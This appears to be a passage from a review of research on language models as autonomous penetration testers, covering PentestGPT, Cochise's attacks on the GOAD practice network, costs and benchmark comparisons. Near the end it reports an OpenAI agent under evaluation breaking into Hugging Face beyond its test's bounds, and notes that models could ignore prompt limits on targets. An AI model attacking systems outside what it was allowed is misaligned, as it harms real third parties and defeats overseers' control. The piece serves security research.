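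A perfect score also means that the twelve machines can no longer be used to tell the strongest models apart. A client who pays for a penetration test also needs to know whether a model can recognise a secure system and stop, and how often it would report a weakness that isn't there. The benchmark has never measured either, because every machine in it has a weakness.

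## What became of the idea, and where do things stand in 2026?

### A few weeks ahead of PentestGPT

Happe and Cito's paper was probably the first to use language models for penetration testing, though the claim is their own. In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, Happe and Cito (2025) collected papers from existing surveys, sorted them by the date they first appeared online, and placed their July 2023 paper first. They qualified this with "given our described methodology", which is fair because their method could only find papers that a survey had already included.

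The claim also covers only language models. Researchers had tried for years to automate penetration testing with other techniques. Happe and Cito cite a survey by Mirsky and colleagues, first posted in 2021, which judged AI too immature to carry out attacks without human supervision and help. Two years later, GPT-3.5 carried out such an attack on one deliberately vulnerable machine.

In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) review 81 papers and credit a 2023 entry, hackingBuddyGPT, with the first privilege escalation by a language model over a live SSH connection. The entry's conference and its attacks through sudo both match *Getting pwn'd by AI*. They also list InterCode, a benchmark from the same year that included CTF tasks, so Happe and Cito's broader claim to be first depends partly on whether such exercises count as penetration testing.

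He and colleagues nevertheless begin their history of the field with PentestGPT, which appeared in August 2023. They describe a first phase in which models only produced text and people ran the commands, and a second in which models had direct access to a command line. But Happe and Cito's script was already running GPT-3.5's commands in July, so the second kind of system came first. Gelei Deng, who co-wrote the survey, also led the work on PentestGPT, so the survey is independent of the Vienna group but not of its closest rival. The two teams must have been working at the same time, and the difference between their designs matters more than a lead of a few weeks.

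In PentestGPT, the model suggested commands, and a human tester ran them, corrected any mistakes and reported the results. The model kept a "Pentesting Task Tree", a nested to-do list that also held its findings, and used it to choose the next task. Deng and colleagues introduced the tree because models lost track of earlier findings and focused too much on recent ones. Happe and Cito's script had the same memory problem, but it ran without a person to notice when GPT-3.5 was repeating itself.

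Happe reports that PentestGPT scored 228 percent better than GPT-3.5 used on its own, and came 24th of 248 teams in a CTF competition. The first figure shows that the task tree and the rest of the design helped the model, but finding out whether the model helped the tester would require a comparison with the same people working unaided. PentestGPT is also an unusual sparring partner, since the model sets the direction and the human does much of the typing.

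In 2024 researchers gave models more reliable ways to call tools, room for much longer prompts and a wider range of targets, including websites. Finding weaknesses was again much harder for a model than exploiting them. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their published descriptions, but only 7 percent without them.

### Cochise

In 2023, Happe and Cito proposed combining high-level planning with hands-on attacks. They did this in Cochise, the system described in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, a paper they first posted in February 2025 and published in a journal that August. Cochise attacked Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public practice network with five Windows servers in three domains, which are groups of accounts and computers under common administration. GOAD also simulates users at work, because some attacks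 depend on capturing their logins.

Cochise starts from a Linux machine inside the network, as in the tests where a client assumes that an attacker has already got in. It divides the work between two components:

- The planner keeps a task tree, an idea taken from PentestGPT. It picks the next task and passes it on with whatever is needed, such as a password found earlier.
- The executor works on that one task. It proposes commands, runs them, reads the output and tries again, for up to ten rounds. It then reports back and loses its memory, and the planner updates the tree.

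The executor is much like the 2023 feedback loop, restarted for every task. A long file listing no longer displaces everything learned in the previous hour, and a fruitless line of attack ends after ten rounds unless the planner assigns more work on it. But the planner has to pass on all the relevant information. Happe and Cito still list unproductive lines of attack and information lost between the two components among the system's limitations.

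The first version of the paper covered one configuration, with OpenAI's o1 as planner and GPT-4o as executor. The later study had five. o1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 can also reason in this way. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 served as the comparison without reasoning. Happe and Cito ran each configuration until two runs in a row produced no new accounts or leads, then raised every configuration to six runs, the largest number any of them had needed. Each run lasted at most two hours. Happe gives these averages per run in his January 2026 slides:

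| Configuration | Cost (US$) | Leads | Accounts taken over | Accounts almost taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 with GPT-4o | 23.28 | 6.66 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.70 | 5.50 | 0.83 | 2.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.59 | 3.50 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.26 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Qwen3 | 1.98 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |

Leads are concrete openings that the system had noted but not yet followed up. Over six runs, o1 with GPT-4o took over eleven accounts, counting repeats across runs, while GPT-4o alone took over two. This fits Happe's view that attacking a network requires strategy as well as commands. But reasoning was not enough by itself, since Qwen3, a small model meant to run on local hardware, took over no accounts.

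The ranking changes if a human can use the results. DeepSeek-V3 rarely finished an attack, but its leads cost about nine cents each, compared with about $3.50 for o1 with GPT-4o. A tester who can finish the attacks might well prefer DeepSeek-V3 if its leads are as good, but the number of leads alone is not enough to judge their quality.

In the runs with o1 and GPT-4o, Happe and Cito found that an average of 35.9 percent of commands were invalid, with individual runs ranging from 27.5 to 45.7 percent. Some commands lacked a required parameter, which the tool reported at once. Others had the right form but a senseless value, such as a placeholder where a scrambled password should have been. These were worse because the tool often reported a network error, which misled the executor about what had gone wrong. In addition, 94 percent of attempts to use one common password-cracking program failed.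 Even so, the system took over at least one account in all six runs, because the executor could usually repair a command or try another tool.

Two episodes bear on whether a model can supply a tester's intuition. In the first, the model searched shared folders for useful files, found a script containing a password, and recognised the password every time it analysed the file. Conventional scanners do not read files this way and then use what they find in the next attack. Testers in the 2023 interviews had described such searches as tedious but promising. In the second, a file held a personal message with a word that hinted at a password. The model recognised two people's names in the message but did not connect them to accounts on the network or try the word as a password.

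GOAD is public, so the models may have read about it in training. Happe and Cito searched the logs of the first six runs for unexplained shortcuts, such as using a password before the model could have found it, and saw none. That makes crude memorisation unlikely. A model could still have learned from write-ups which kinds of attack tend to work on GOAD, without leaving such shortcuts in the logs.

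They put the cost per compromised account at $17.47, the average of the per-account costs of six runs. Dividing the total cost by the eleven accounts gives about $12.60. They conclude that the system is competitive with testing companies, which charge $100 to $300 an hour. No professional tester attacked GOAD for the same two hours, so a professional's cost per account is unknown. A tester's fee also covers a report and judgement about which findings matter.

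### From single accounts to whole domains

By the end of 2025 the same network had become much easier for models. Around 20 December, Happe tried a revised Cochise with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and took full control of two of the three domains for one or two euros. In his slides he notes that the system might be over-fitted to GOAD, but that the logs look reasonable. On 24 April 2026 he answered the question in his paper's title with "They can" and wrote that a recent version "reliably" took over one or two domains for less than two euros.

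In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) then published a small, 630-line Python version of the system for other researchers to use as a baseline. They ran it five times with each of two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Every run took over at least one domain, and three of the five runs with each model took over all three. With so few runs, the true rate of complete success could be anywhere from roughly 25% to nearly 90%.

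Opus took over about 38 accounts an hour at a cost of $21.35, and Gemini about 16 at a cost of $1.75, though both figures varied widely between runs. The earlier pairing of o1 and GPT-4o had managed about one account an hour. Some of the increase comes from counting accounts, because an attacker who controls a domain's main server can copy the login data of every user stored there. The number of domains is therefore the better guide to progress. In the meantime, Happe and Cito had also given the software a separate store for findings and compromised accounts, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the models.

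Stronger models probably account for most of the improvement. Happe and Cito write that complex early systems have given way to simpler ones with stronger models, and ask whether elaborate supporting software is only a temporary fix. In their own trial, a minimal agent written for programming tasks broke into GOAD but did not get much further. They tested only one agent with one model, and they still expect the amount of supporting software to shrink.

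Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, found similar results in a much larger comparison. They ran 13 open-source attack programs on the same challenges with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Three single-agent programs ranked in the top six on easy and medium tasks. Two commercial coding assistants, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, beat most of the specialised programs with little more than a simple prompt. The assistants used their own set-ups, so differences in design may not fully explain this last result, but it suggests that a plain loop is a better starting point than it looked in 2023. Memory still mattered a great deal, and complicated programs often did worse because they managed it badly.

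Peng and colleagues also measured false claims of success, which the twelve-machine benchmark did not. In a CTF exercise, a player proves success by finding a secret string called a flag. Eight of the 13 programs reported a false flag at least once, for instance by mistaking random-looking text for the real one. Replacing the underlying model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. In a paid test for a client, a program that makes this mistake may stop early and report a break-in that never happened.

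In a challenge that required combining several vulnerabilities, only 16.67 percent of attempts completed the chain. This is a reason to be careful about generalising from GOAD, where an attacker has many separate weaknesses to choose from. Happe and Cito compare GOAD to the network of a badly maintained small or medium-sized business, and say that it now leaves little room to measure further progress. They suggest testing against hardened networks and active defenders next.

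### Stronger models and a real break-in

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, went further than the models in these comparisons. According to Happe, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. This is much better evidence of planning than gaining a single root account, because an early mistake or forgotten finding can make later steps fail. Happe also notes the institute's caveat that the model could exploit only weakly secured systems, but says that most systems are weakly secured.

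The consulting firm Booz Allen later ranked 18 models. Claude Mythos scored 80, Grok-4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. When it started with a stolen employee login, Mythos gained administrator control in every attempt. It also took over the domain from outside with no login, which no other model managed. Three other models took full control of the domain under easier conditions.

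However, each score applies only to a particular combination of model and software. Claude Sonnet 5 placed 15th with a score of 13, but Booz Allen then showed that the model could do better than its ranking suggested when paired with a cheap additional program. This casts some doubt on the idea that supporting software no longer matters. A strong model may need little of it, but the right addition may make a weak model dangerous, so a low score for a model on its own is not good evidence that it is safe.

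All these attacks took place on practice targets. In July 2026, however, an OpenAI agent under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company with real users, although its attacks were supposed to stay inside the test. In 2023 Happe and Cito had worried mainly about criminals misusing a tool like theirs. The break-in adds the risk that researchers lose control of a legitimate test.

Cochise has some protection against this. The program runs on one computer and sends its commands to another inside the practice network, so the model cannot change the program or delete the logs. Only the first computer needs an internet connection, to reach the model's provider. The prompt also lists the addresses the model may attack, but the model could ignore this instruction. Disconnecting the practice network from the internet would block attacks on outside systems, and the replication instructions describe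 this as an option. However, Cochise generally needs internet access to install missing tools by itself, which is one of its strengths.

### Did testers get their sparring partner?

Most of the evidence since 2023 is about models carrying out attacks themselves. PentestGPT originally relied on a human at the keyboard, but by 2026 Happe and Cito were listing its current version as autonomous. Researchers have usually compared models with people by having the two compete. For example, a paper by He and colleagues cites a study in which GPT-4 placed in the top 11.5 percent of teams in a live hacking competition. Such a result helps in judging whether a model could replace some competitors, but it doesn't show whether those competitors would have done better with the model's advice.

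Professional testers took part in the first Cochise study only after the system had run. They read the logs, counted compromised accounts and identified openings that the system had missed or left unused. Happe and Cito suggested that a human could save time by following up the remaining leads. To measure the time saved, they would have needed to give the leads to only some testers, then compare how long each group took and what it found.

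In *On the Surprising Efficacy*, Happe and Cito describe a case from the neighbouring field of vulnerability research, where Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Heelan chose the relevant part of the code, told the model what type of flaw to look for and explained how an attacker might reach it. He then ran the same prompt 100 times, and eight runs identified the flaw. Used this way, with an expert sorting through its answers, the model is close to what Happe and Cito meant by a sparring partner, but this is a single success by someone who already knew where to look.

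Happe considers consistency one of the most important open problems, because a system that succeeds in one run out of ten is of little use to a professional. Consistency matters less when the system only gives advice, since a tester can discard bad ideas, but trying those ideas on a live network can lock users out of their accounts or crash a server.

In January 2026, two and a half years after the paper, Happe was still working with the University of Klagenfurt to find participants for a study of how people use language models in offensive security. In his slides, he also warns that people who depend on models may lose their skills.

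By April Happe was more definite about which jobs were at risk. Many assignments amount to running through a checklist, picking out the easy weaknesses and writing a report, and he thought this work was "in trouble". He expected unusual systems and unstated assumptions to need human testers for longer. In 2023 he and Cito had hoped that an AI sparring partner would be especially useful to novices, but novices learn the trade through routine work, which the same technology may now take away. Happe admits he has no convincing answer to where the next generation of senior testers will come from. In the near term he still favours using models to assist testers, as sparring partners, for enumeration, or for advice on a tool the tester hasn't used for two years.
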